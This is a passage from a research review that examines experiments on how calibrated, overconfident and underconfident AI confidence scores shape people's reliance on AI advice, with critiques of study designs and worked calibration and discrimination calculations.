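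The random version doesn't rule this out. Its numbers were similarly extreme and its correlation was significantly lower, so Nizri and colleagues conclude that the displayed numbers can't be the only cause. They are right about that, because people who watch a forecast fail again and again will stop following it, however extreme its numbers are. But the comparison at issue is between the calibrated version with and without the prospect-theory correction, and both had real outcomes. A better control would have spread the calibrated numbers out by the same amount with a different formula.

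One result counts against spread as the full explanation. In the rain task, the prospect-theory correction alone gave a lower correlation than both corrections together. Using that correction alone should have produced the widest spread of all, because an overconfident network's numbers are already too far apart. But too much stretching may also lower the correlation, because it pushes many different forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

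Nizri and colleagues also don't make clear which version of the prediction they used in the correlation. They call it both "the method predictions" and "the system's predictions", which could mean the number on the screen or the probability before the prospect-theory correction. The choice makes no difference in the example with two forecasts, but it affects the interpretation when there are many different forecasts. If people distort probabilities as the theory describes, the correction should bring their ratings into line with the calibrated probability, not with the exaggerated number they see. A higher correlation with the number on the screen would therefore not show that the correction works as intended.

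Straightening the curve in the weighting function can add almost nothing to a correlation, because the stated probabilities and their weights already have a correlation of 0.998 for forecasts spread evenly from 10% to 90%. Prospect theory does predict that people respond too weakly to differences between probabilities. Exaggerating the numbers makes up for that, and the higher correlation may reflect a real change in how strongly people responded. But most kinds of exaggeration would have a similar effect, whether or not prospect theory is right about the cause.

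### Whether the decisions were better

Participants can follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. In the rain task, nobody gained or lost anything by cancelling, so no rating was right or wrong. In the loan task, participants who gave a rating of 5 gained a 10-cent bonus if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not. For a rating of 4, they gained or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 had the same stakes as 5 and 4, except that participants gained money if the borrower failed to repay and lost it if the borrower repaid. A rating of 3 paid nothing.

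Under these rules, a loan with a 70% chance of repayment earns an average of 4 cents with a rating of 5 but only 2 cents with a rating of 4. The most profitable strategy is to give a 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not and a 1 otherwise. If the predictions are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, ratings given this way have a correlation of about 0.87 with the predictions. Matching each rating to the probability as closely as the scale allows raises the correlation to about 0.97 but earns around 30% less. So the correlation could rise while participants' decisions get worse.

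The bonuses would be a better measure. Someone who always gave the strongest rating in favor of the loan network's prediction would have earned about $1.20 on average. The actual mean was $0.31, although this includes the random version, where following the system earned nothing on average. Participants had room to improve, but Nizri and colleagues report the mean bonus only for all versions combined. The loan task also recorded a rating before and after each prediction, and the change between them would show the prediction's influence more directly than a correlation does.

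### Larger differences in calibration

Users do seem to notice larger differences in calibration. Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, had 130 people check a classifier's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. A green border marked confidence of 80% or more, and a yellow border marked lower confidence. One classifier was highly confident both when it was right and when it was wrong, while the other's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Compared with participants who worked with the first classifier, those who worked with the second wrote several times as often that it was accurate when confident, and about half as often that it was unreliable.

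These are counts of written comments without significance tests, and the second classifier was not a recalibrated copy of the first. Its developers had trained it on additional images from outside the two categories, so its confidence probably also separated right from wrong answers better. That would help users find mistakes in a way that recalibration alone often can't. Still, the contrast with the rain forecasts suggests that the size of the miscalibration matters. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), badly miscalibrated confidence did change people's decisions.

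## Experiments that script the system's confidence to be right or wrong

To study larger calibration errors than a real classifier makes, researchers can script the system's answers and confidence. In two studies that did this, people made worse decisions when the confidence was wrong. The first study set the system's average confidence ten points above or below its accuracy, which is the kind of error recalibration corrects. This changed how often people followed the advice but had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the system. The second study found a much larger effect on decisions, but it varied how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can do little to change.

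### Shifting the average confidence

In two online experiments first released in 2024, researchers asked 252 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the system's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. On their own, people got about 65% of the photographs right. The system was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its average confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for a third (overconfident).

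Each group had 42 people. They worked through 10 practice photographs, answered questions about their trust in the system, and then worked through 30 more photographs. The researchers gave no feedback on those 30, to imitate work in which nobody learns the right answer straight away. In the first experiment, they gave none during practice either.

| First experiment | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
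|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 30 photographs | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Right answers given up, out of 30 photographs | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Trust in the predictions (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the confidence score (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 5.11 | 4.92 |

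The second and third rows follow from the published averages if participants who changed an answer always changed it to the system's.

People switched more often when the system was more confident, but their accuracy improved most in the calibrated group. That group ended at roughly 77%, better than either the people or the system alone. With the underconfident system, participants corrected about two fewer of their errors than those in the calibrated group. With the overconfident one, they corrected about as many errors as the calibrated group but gave up more right answers. Over-reliance, as the researchers measured it, was 28% in the calibrated group and 41% in the overconfident one. Under-reliance was 73% in the calibrated group and 83% in the underconfident one. These under-reliance rates are high partly because they count every photograph on which the advice was right and the participant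 didn't switch, including those the participant had already got right.

The overconfident system's extra persuasiveness led only to extra mistakes, which is a little odd. If every score simply rises by ten points, people should follow more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Chance may explain this, since with groups this small the difference in corrected answers is uncertain by about one photograph either way.

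The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the predictions, the confidence scores or the system's overall capability. For trust in the confidence scores, the 95% interval for the difference between the calibrated and overconfident groups extends about 0.4 points either way on the seven-point scale, so a small effect is still possible. Most participants did not notice the miscalibration and assumed that the confidence was accurate. They had little chance of noticing, because they saw ten photographs and were not told which answers were right.

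Confidence affected behaviour more in the photograph experiment than in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, where higher confidence had no clear effect on how often people followed the predictions. The speed-dating participants knew how accurate the classifier had been, from a stated figure and from their own experience. The people judging photographs had only its stated confidence to judge it by, so they had more reason to use it.

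In this experiment, "calibrated" meant only that average confidence equalled average accuracy. The scores for single photographs varied by up to 15% around the average. If they were spread evenly over 15 points on either side and were unrelated to whether the answer was right, the calibrated system's 85% answers and its 55% answers would both be right 70% of the time. Its ECE would be about 0.075, compared with about 0.11 for the other two systems. It is unclear from the published description whether right answers tended to get higher scores. If they did so to the same extent in all three groups, the experiment changed the level of confidence without changing how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as temperature scaling does with two classes. That makes it the closer of the two studies to a test of recalibration.

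The system's level of confidence and how well that confidence fit its accuracy still changed together, because accuracy was always 70%. Separating them would require groups whose systems also differ in accuracy. But the results give some evidence that fit matters by itself. If people did better just because a system was more confident, the overconfident group would have gained the most, and it didn't.

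### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

The second experiment used the same task with 126 new participants and tested whether a warning would help. Before the practice photographs, the researchers told each group whether its system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the page with this explanation and confirm that they understood it. During practice they received feedback on every photograph, and afterwards learned the system's accuracy and their own.

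| Second experiment | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 30 photographs | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Right answers given up, out of 30 photographs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Trust in the predictions (1 to 7) | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |
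| Trust in the confidence score (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.92 | 4.18 |

Most participants now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions were no better. With the overconfident system, they gave up fewer right answers (1.7, down from 3.5) but corrected fewer wrong ones (4.1, down from 5.6). These changes nearly cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 points, a difference well within chance. Under-reliance, as the researchers measured it, rose from 73% to 80%.

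Trust in the overconfident system's score fell from 4.92 to 4.18, which is reasonable because the score was wrong. Trust in its predictions also fell, from 5.22 to 4.42, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before. Learning that the system is right 70% of the time can't explain this drop, because the calibrated group received the same kind of feedback and its trust hardly changed.

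Someone who knows that a score is ten points too high can subtract ten and behave like the calibrated group. Participants overcorrected, switching to the system's answer after 46% of disagreements, compared with 59% in the calibrated group. The wording may have encouraged this, because its example of overconfidence was a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap.

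But the wording can't explain the results for the underconfident system. The example in the wording was a system that reports 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which is a reason to follow the advice more. Yet trust in the predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, and participants switched less often than the calibrated group. The researchers suggest that people judge computers as they judge colleagues, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. Alternatively, announcing any fault may lower trust in the whole system. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

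The second experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, because participants received both. Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker than comparisons within each one, because the researchers recruited participants for each separately. They conclude that the real remedy is to calibrate the system's confidence. Their limited data support this, since the calibrated groups gained the most in both experiments.

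### High and low confidence on logic puzzles

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a pilot test, people solved about 26% of them, not far above the 20% they would get by guessing. As in the photograph task, participants answered first, saw advice and then gave a final answer. They also rated how useful the advice was.

Fregosi and colleagues scripted the system's advice, controlling when it was right and how confident it sounded. The advice was right on ten logic puzzles and wrong on ten, and came with a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers chose logic puzzles to keep specialist knowledge from affecting the results, and words instead of percentages because people disagree about what a percentage means. For example, one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had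 treated it as medium.

Eight of the puzzles counted as calibrated because they paired right advice with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. Seven were miscalibrated, with high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in right advice. The other five had medium confidence, to make the system more believable.

The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the "calibrated" puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones (0 to 4). The other results are in the table.

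| Puzzles | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Perceived utility (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| "Miscalibrated" | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Automation bias is the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept the right answer. Conservatism bias is the number of times people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by the number of times they corrected it. A value above 1 means the worse response was more common. So when right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it.

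When advice is wrong, the "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" rows cover the same puzzles, which is why both have an automation bias of 0.46. When advice is right, the "calibrated" and "high confidence" rows cover the same puzzles, and their conservatism biases are almost equal. People followed high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice, and this alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose someone can't tell good advice from bad and simply accepts every high-confidence suggestion and rejects every low-confidence one. This person would accept all the right advice and none of the wrong advice on the "calibrated" puzzles, and do the reverse on the "miscalibrated" ones.

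Fregosi and colleagues think that participants may also have sensed whether the system's confidence was justified, since they rated the "calibrated" advice as more useful. That difference is only 0.12 on a four-point scale, while the difference between high and low confidence is 0.61, so perceived usefulness evidently depended much more on how confident the system sounded. The smaller difference may not come from calibration, because the calibrated and uncalibrated conditions used different puzzles.

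### Every puzzle stayed in one condition

All 184 participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and the same label. Each puzzle was either "calibrated" for everyone or "miscalibrated" for everyone, so any difference between the conditions could be due to differences between the eight puzzles in one condition and the seven in the other.

Fregosi and colleagues used complexity criteria from earlier studies to select puzzles of comparable difficulty across conditions. This helps, but equally difficult puzzles can still differ in how easily people can check advice, which affects how much the advice helps. Some puzzles are hard to solve but have an answer that is obviously right once someone points it out, so people will accept right advice on them whatever the confidence label. Wrong answers can also be more tempting on some puzzles than on others. The results weakly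 suggest that such differences mattered. If only the label mattered, automation bias at medium confidence should have fallen between the levels at low and high confidence. It was the lowest of the three, although its confidence interval overlaps with the one for low confidence.

The order of the puzzles may matter too. Fregosi and colleagues randomized it, except that the first three puzzles had neither wrong advice nor "miscalibrated" confidence, so that participants wouldn't lose faith in the system at once. People may have been more willing to follow advice during those three puzzles than after a dozen with a system that was wrong half the time.

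The confidence interval around the 20-point gain is narrow because there were many participants, but it doesn't account for these problems, and another set of eight puzzles might give a different result. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed items and order may have confounded the comparison, and they recommend random orders for future studies. Showing each puzzle with high confidence to half of the participants and with low confidence to the other half would remove most of this problem. The direction of the effect is probably right, because the gap between 20 points and 2 is large and people's preference for confident advice is plausible on other grounds, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

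### Discrimination under the name of calibration

The puzzle experiment's definition of calibration would be a problem even with a better design. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a classifier that gets seven of ten answers right at 70% confidence is calibrated on those ten, including the three errors. Under the experiment's definition, those three errors would be "miscalibrated" items if 70% counts as high confidence.

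The table illustrates this with eight answers, half of them right. The original scores are 90% or 60%, and recalibration replaces each with the share of right answers among those with the same score. The last column gives the scores that would make every answer "calibrated" in the puzzle experiment's sense. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

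| Answers | Original score | After recalibration | High if right, low if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| One wrong | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| One right | 60% | 25% | 100% |
| Three wrong | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Recalibration removes all of the calibration error, but one wrong answer still has the higher score and one right answer still has the lower one. If a display labelled the higher score "high confidence" and the lower one "low confidence", six answers would be "calibrated" and two "miscalibrated", before and after the correction. Correcting the scores alone cannot produce the numbers in the last column, because answers with identical scores would need different numbers.

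The seven "miscalibrated" puzzles are even more extreme: every wrong answer has high confidence and every right answer has low confidence, so the AUC is zero. A correction that must preserve the order of the scores can't reverse them. At most, it can give every answer the same confidence, which makes the scores calibrated but useless for deciding which advice to follow. The 18-point difference between the two conditions is therefore between perfect discrimination and perfectly reversed discrimination, and it can't be used to predict how recalibrating a real classifier would affect its users.

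Fregosi and colleagues varied both the level and the order of the confidence scores, and Meyers and colleagues' two cat-and-dog classifiers probably differed in both as well. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) lists four calibration conditions: standard confidence, overconfidence, underconfidence and "reverse confidence". If the reversal means what its name suggests, it changes the order of the scores, while the other three conditions can differ in level alone.

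### What discrimination does for the user

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) distinguish calibration from discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. They note that Platt scaling can often improve calibration after training, while better sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. Fregosi and colleagues, however, describe miscalibration as poor metacognitive sensitivity, citing work by Li and Steyvers.

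They also derived how much each should matter to an ideal user. In their model, the log odds of the system's confidence follow one normal distribution when the system is right and another, with a lower mean, when it is wrong. The two distributions have the same standard deviation, and $d$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

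Let $\theta$ be the system's accuracy and $h$ the user's accuracy without help, which for simplicity is the same for every case. The user knows how often the system is right at each level of confidence, follows it whenever that figure is at least $h$, and otherwise keeps their own answer. The final accuracy is

$$\theta\,[1 - \Phi(r)] + h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1 - \theta)\,\Phi(r + d)], \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(h) - \mathrm{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2},$$

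where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term covers right advice that is confident enough for the user to accept. The second covers all the advice below the cut-off, where the user is right with probability $h$.

The formula contains the accuracies and $d$ but not the level of the confidence scores. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds of the confidence by a positive number and adds a constant. This moves both means and changes the spread, but $d$ and the final accuracy stay the same. Recalibration therefore doesn't improve the final accuracy of a user who already knows how often the system is right at each score.

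Li and Steyvers tested how much discrimination matters with 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the system's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each did this 100 times with one of five systems. The table compares their final accuracy with the formula's result for a user who is right 55% of the time without the system, which was the average in the experiment.

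| System's accuracy | AUC | Final accuracy by the formula | Final accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With the system's accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination raised the final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The least accurate system helped people as much as the best of the others because its confidence identified nearly all of its mistakes. These results make it more plausible that Fregosi and colleagues found a real effect, but they also support attributing that effect to discrimination.

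The level of confidence clearly changed people's decisions in the photograph experiments. This doesn't contradict the formula, because Li and Steyvers assume a user who has learned what the scores mean, and they admit that real people fall short of this. Participants in the first photograph experiment had no feedback from which to learn it, so a wrong level misled them. Given feedback, people may be able to correct for a wrong level in their heads, as the 200 participants in *Learning to Trust* did to some extent.

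## Whether users correct miscalibrated confidence for themselves

If users learn to read an overconfident system's 90% as 70%, recalibrating the system can do little more for them. In one experiment, people learned this kind of correction within 50 trials. But they got immediate feedback, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Under more ordinary conditions, people corrected much less or not at all. Users who have learned a correction may also keep applying it after recalibration has made it unnecessary.

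### Learning to read a distorted scale

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. Participants then saw a system's answer about which colour was most common, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the system was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. They did this 50 times and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could base their judgements only on the system's confidence.

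Li and Steyvers gave four groups of people a system that was right half the time. They drew the log odds of its confidence from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 and varied the means between groups.

| Condition | Mean log odds when right | Mean log odds when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | −1 | 62% | 86% |
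| Overconfident | 2 | 0 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 0 | −2 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 42% | 69% |

Someone who accepted the overconfident system's answers when its confidence was above 50% and rejected them when it was below would have been right about 75% of the time. By the end, the group was right 87% of the time, which shows that people learned to discount the system's confidence. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right ones.

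The standard group improved by 24 points even though its best cut-off was just 50%, so much of the improvement in every group probably came from learning to use the stated confidence at all. The overconfident group started seven points behind the standard group and caught up. This relative gain better measures how much people learned about the overconfidence.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of that group as non-learners because they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% were non-learners. These percentages are rough, since someone guessing would score above 60% about 13% of the time.

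### The log-odds model

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which the log odds of perceived accuracy are a linear function of the log odds of stated confidence. If $c_t$ is the confidence on trial $t$ and $v_t$ is the participant's estimate of the chance that the system is right, then

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1 - v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1 - c_t}.$$

The intercept $b_t$ is baseline trust, and the slope $w_t$ is sensitivity to the confidence score. The curve is the same as in Platt scaling, except that the user fits it mentally, one case at a time. A user with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every confidence score at face value.

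After each trial, the participant compares the estimate with the outcome $g_t$, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$ changes both parameters:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1 - c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ depending on whether the system was right or wrong.

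Suppose a participant in the overconfident group starts with the group's average intercept of 0.62 and a slope of 0.6. The system displays 60% confidence, which has log odds of 0.405. The participant's log odds are $0.62 + 0.6 \times 0.405 = 0.86$, so they estimate a 70% chance that the system is right. The system is wrong, so the error is −0.70. After wrong answers, this group's estimated learning rates were 0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope. The intercept falls to $0.62 - 0.46 \times 0.70 = 0.30$, and the slope falls to 0.59. The next time the system displays 60% confidence, the participant estimates a 63% chance that it is right.

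By the last trial, the group's intercept $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and its slope $w$ had risen to about 2.8. A participant's estimate crosses 50% where the system's stated log odds equal $-b/w$. By these averages, people at first believed the system when its stated confidence was above about 26%, and by the end only when it was above about 66%. The best cut-off was about 73%, so they had made most of the correction.

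The model matched 75% of individual judgements. Li and Steyvers also interpret the different learning rates as a sign that people pay most attention to the most informative errors, but that is less certain. Wrong answers in the overconfident condition had log odds close to zero, so they would hardly change the slope whatever the learning rate was, and the estimate of 0.05 must be imprecise.

People may also learn less smoothly than the equations imply. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people reported, after feedback, how likely an AI system was to be right in future. The reported number didn't change in 67.3% of trials, though Biswas and colleagues caution that people may still have learned something too small to report. Li and Steyvers inferred beliefs from choices, which avoids this problem but can't show whether the beliefs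 moved gradually or in jumps.

### Why the standard condition was not calibrated

The "standard" system's average confidence was 50%, the same as its accuracy, but it was far from calibrated. Let $x$ be the log odds of its stated confidence. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, the log odds that an answer was right are the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid x)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{(x + 1)^2 - (x - 1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8x$$

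For a calibrated system, the result would be $x$. At a stated confidence of 60%, $x$ is 0.405 and $8x$ is 3.24, so the system was right about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives $8(x - 1)$ for the overconfident system and $8(x + 1)$ for the underconfident one.

| Stated confidence | Standard: share right | Overconfident: share right | Underconfident: share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 77% |
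| 40% | 4% | almost 0 | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 23% | almost 100% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 96% | almost 100% |

The standard system's expected calibration error was about 0.25, so the experiment had no calibrated group for comparison. Even the "overconfident" system was right more than 80% of the time when its stated confidence was 80%. Participants only needed to find the point on the confidence scale where answers changed from wrong to right, rather than learn that 90% really means 70%.

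Correcting the overconfident system's stated confidence is much easier than correcting a typical classifier's. Suppose a classifier states 90% but is right 70% of the time at that score. A user who knows that the true rate is either 90% or 70%, and weighs the evidence perfectly, would need about 20 such predictions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 70%. The overconfident system was wrong 99% of the time when it stated 60%, so three or four answers would provide equally strong evidence against the 60%.

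### Learning with weaker evidence

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, found that people did not correct for miscalibrated confidence when confidence was a less perfect guide. Their 60 participants watched two advisers, presented as other people, do a picture task 120 times and saw the right answer each time. Every 30 trials, they also saw how many answers each adviser had got right and how confident each had been on average. They then placed 60 bets on cases where the advisers disagreed, without seeing the pictures or getting feedback.

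In the main comparison, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. To choose well, participants had to adjust for stated confidence by about 15 points. With an overconfident adviser, the average adjustment was 0.4 points (95% interval −2.3 to 3.2), so participants as a group took the stated confidence at face value. With an underconfident one, they adjusted by about four points in the wrong direction. But when the advisers were equally confident and one was more accurate, participants adjusted by 13 points, close to the ideal 15. They had evidently learned how accurate the advisers were without learning to correct for the advisers' miscalibrated confidence.

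People in this experiment also had to keep track of two advisers, and they watched before they had anything at stake. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. They had 135 people identify objects in noisy photographs, see a real classifier's advice and answer again, with feedback on each of 192 photographs. Some saw the classifier's confidence and others only its top answer. For the least accurate of three classifiers, showing the confidence raised the odds of switching answers by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. The researchers suspect that this classifier's high calibration error was the cause, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of low accuracy. If they are right, people did not learn to correct its confidence fully, even with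 feedback on every photograph.

Users often don't get immediate feedback, but unlike Li and Steyvers' participants, they often know something about the question, and that knowledge can partly replace feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and then heard from one of four advisers. All the advisers sounded sure half the time. Two were always right when they sounded sure, while for the other two, sounding sure was unrelated to being right. Participants trusted and followed the first two more, and the difference did not depend significantly on whether they got feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people without feedback use their own most confident answers to check the adviser. But the groups with and without feedback had only 23 people each, and the experiment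 varied the advisers' discrimination while holding their average confidence constant.

This check works only if people's own answers are reasonably good. Pescetelli and Yeung set the difficulty so that their participants were right about 71% of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-choice questions that a test group had answered correctly only 47% of the time. With feedback, an always-accurate AI assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and an always-inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These assistants differed in accuracy, not stated confidence, but people who can't detect a system that is always wrong are unlikely to notice when a system's stated confidence is 90% and should be 70%.

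### Confidently wrong answers

Real systems may also be miscalibrated only on some inputs or for a short time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied such cases with a betting game. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a system's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome.

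Normally the system was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when right and between 20% and 55% when wrong. It was therefore always right when its confidence was above 55% and always wrong when it was below 45%, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call this mode calibrated. Someone who believed only the answers with confidence above 45% would judge about 91% of all answers correctly. A control group of 39 people saw only this mode. Another 30 people saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones.

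Participants in the control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly, while those who saw the five confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. The researchers also compared each person's bets before and after those five answers and estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. They also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings from question 19 on | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
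|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The groups had 27 to 39 people, so small differences between rows mean little. After five confidently wrong answers, participants eventually judged the system almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. So they largely regained the ability to read the confidence score, but not their willingness to bet on it. This difference makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Li and Steyvers, who measured only the judgements. Their participants also faced a constant distortion, whereas in the betting game high scores accompanied right answers, then wrong ones, then right ones again.

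Five wrong answers in a row lower a system's observed accuracy as well as its calibration, and no group in the experiment saw five wrong answers with low confidence. But another 40 people saw five *right* answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Although their system had been more accurate than the control group's, they bet significantly less afterwards and earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 in the group that saw confidently wrong answers. Miscalibration therefore seems to reduce users' bets and earnings even when the system's accuracy doesn't fall.

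When only the maths answers or only the trivia answers were confidently wrong, users bet 0.94 cents less on that type of question and also 0.53 cents less on the other.

ECE was between 0.28 and 0.30 in every group, including the control group, so it did not reflect any of this. (The paper prints these values with a percent sign, but the distributions imply that they are fractions.) A developer who checked only the ECE would have missed the answers that made users lose trust in the system.

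### Users who have adapted to the old numbers

Recalibration can mislead people who already correct the numbers for themselves. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time when it states 90%, and a long-standing user has learned to read 90% as 70%. In the log-odds model, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.35 would produce this reading. After recalibration, the classifier states 70% instead. If the user still applies the old correction, they read 70% as 38%, which is 32 points too low, and may reject advice that they should accept. A new user who takes the stated number at face value would be 20 points too high before recalibration and right after it.

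The size of the error depends on what the user has learned. A user with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.39 would also read 90% as 70%, but would read the new 70% as 58%. Feedback would gradually correct either user's error. At a learning rate of 0.3 for the intercept, the 32-point error would halve after about ten predictions, on average. Without feedback, the user has little reason to change how they read the classifier's confidence.

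Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that users who have learned where a system fails can do worse after an update makes it more accurate. In their game, workers labelled 150 objects, each time either accepting an AI system's label or paying to work out the right one. They learned which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 rounds, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version failed on objects that the old one had labelled correctly, the workers' results were worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again. Updates that introduced no new errors improved the results.

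Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Temperature scaling would get a perfect score because it never changes a predicted class, even though it can change nearly every confidence score that users have learned to interpret. A measure for recalibration would have to reflect whether users who still interpreted the scores the old way would make good decisions.

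Some of a system's users will probably have learned to discount its confidence while others still take it at face value, so the same correction can help one user and mislead another. Trust also may not recover by itself if a developer repairs the system without telling users. In the betting game, the system went back to normal after the confidently wrong answers, but bets did not come back up over 45 normal answers.

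Telling users about the change seems sensible, although participants in the photograph experiments overcorrected when they learned that a system was overconfident. Here, users would instead be told that the numbers are now right. None of these experiments recalibrated a system during use, so a study would need to switch the numbers partway through to measure any harm from the change. Changing the format at the same time, say from "90%" to "right in 7 out of 10 similar cases", might discourage users from applying the old correction to the new number.

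## Showing more confidence than is warranted

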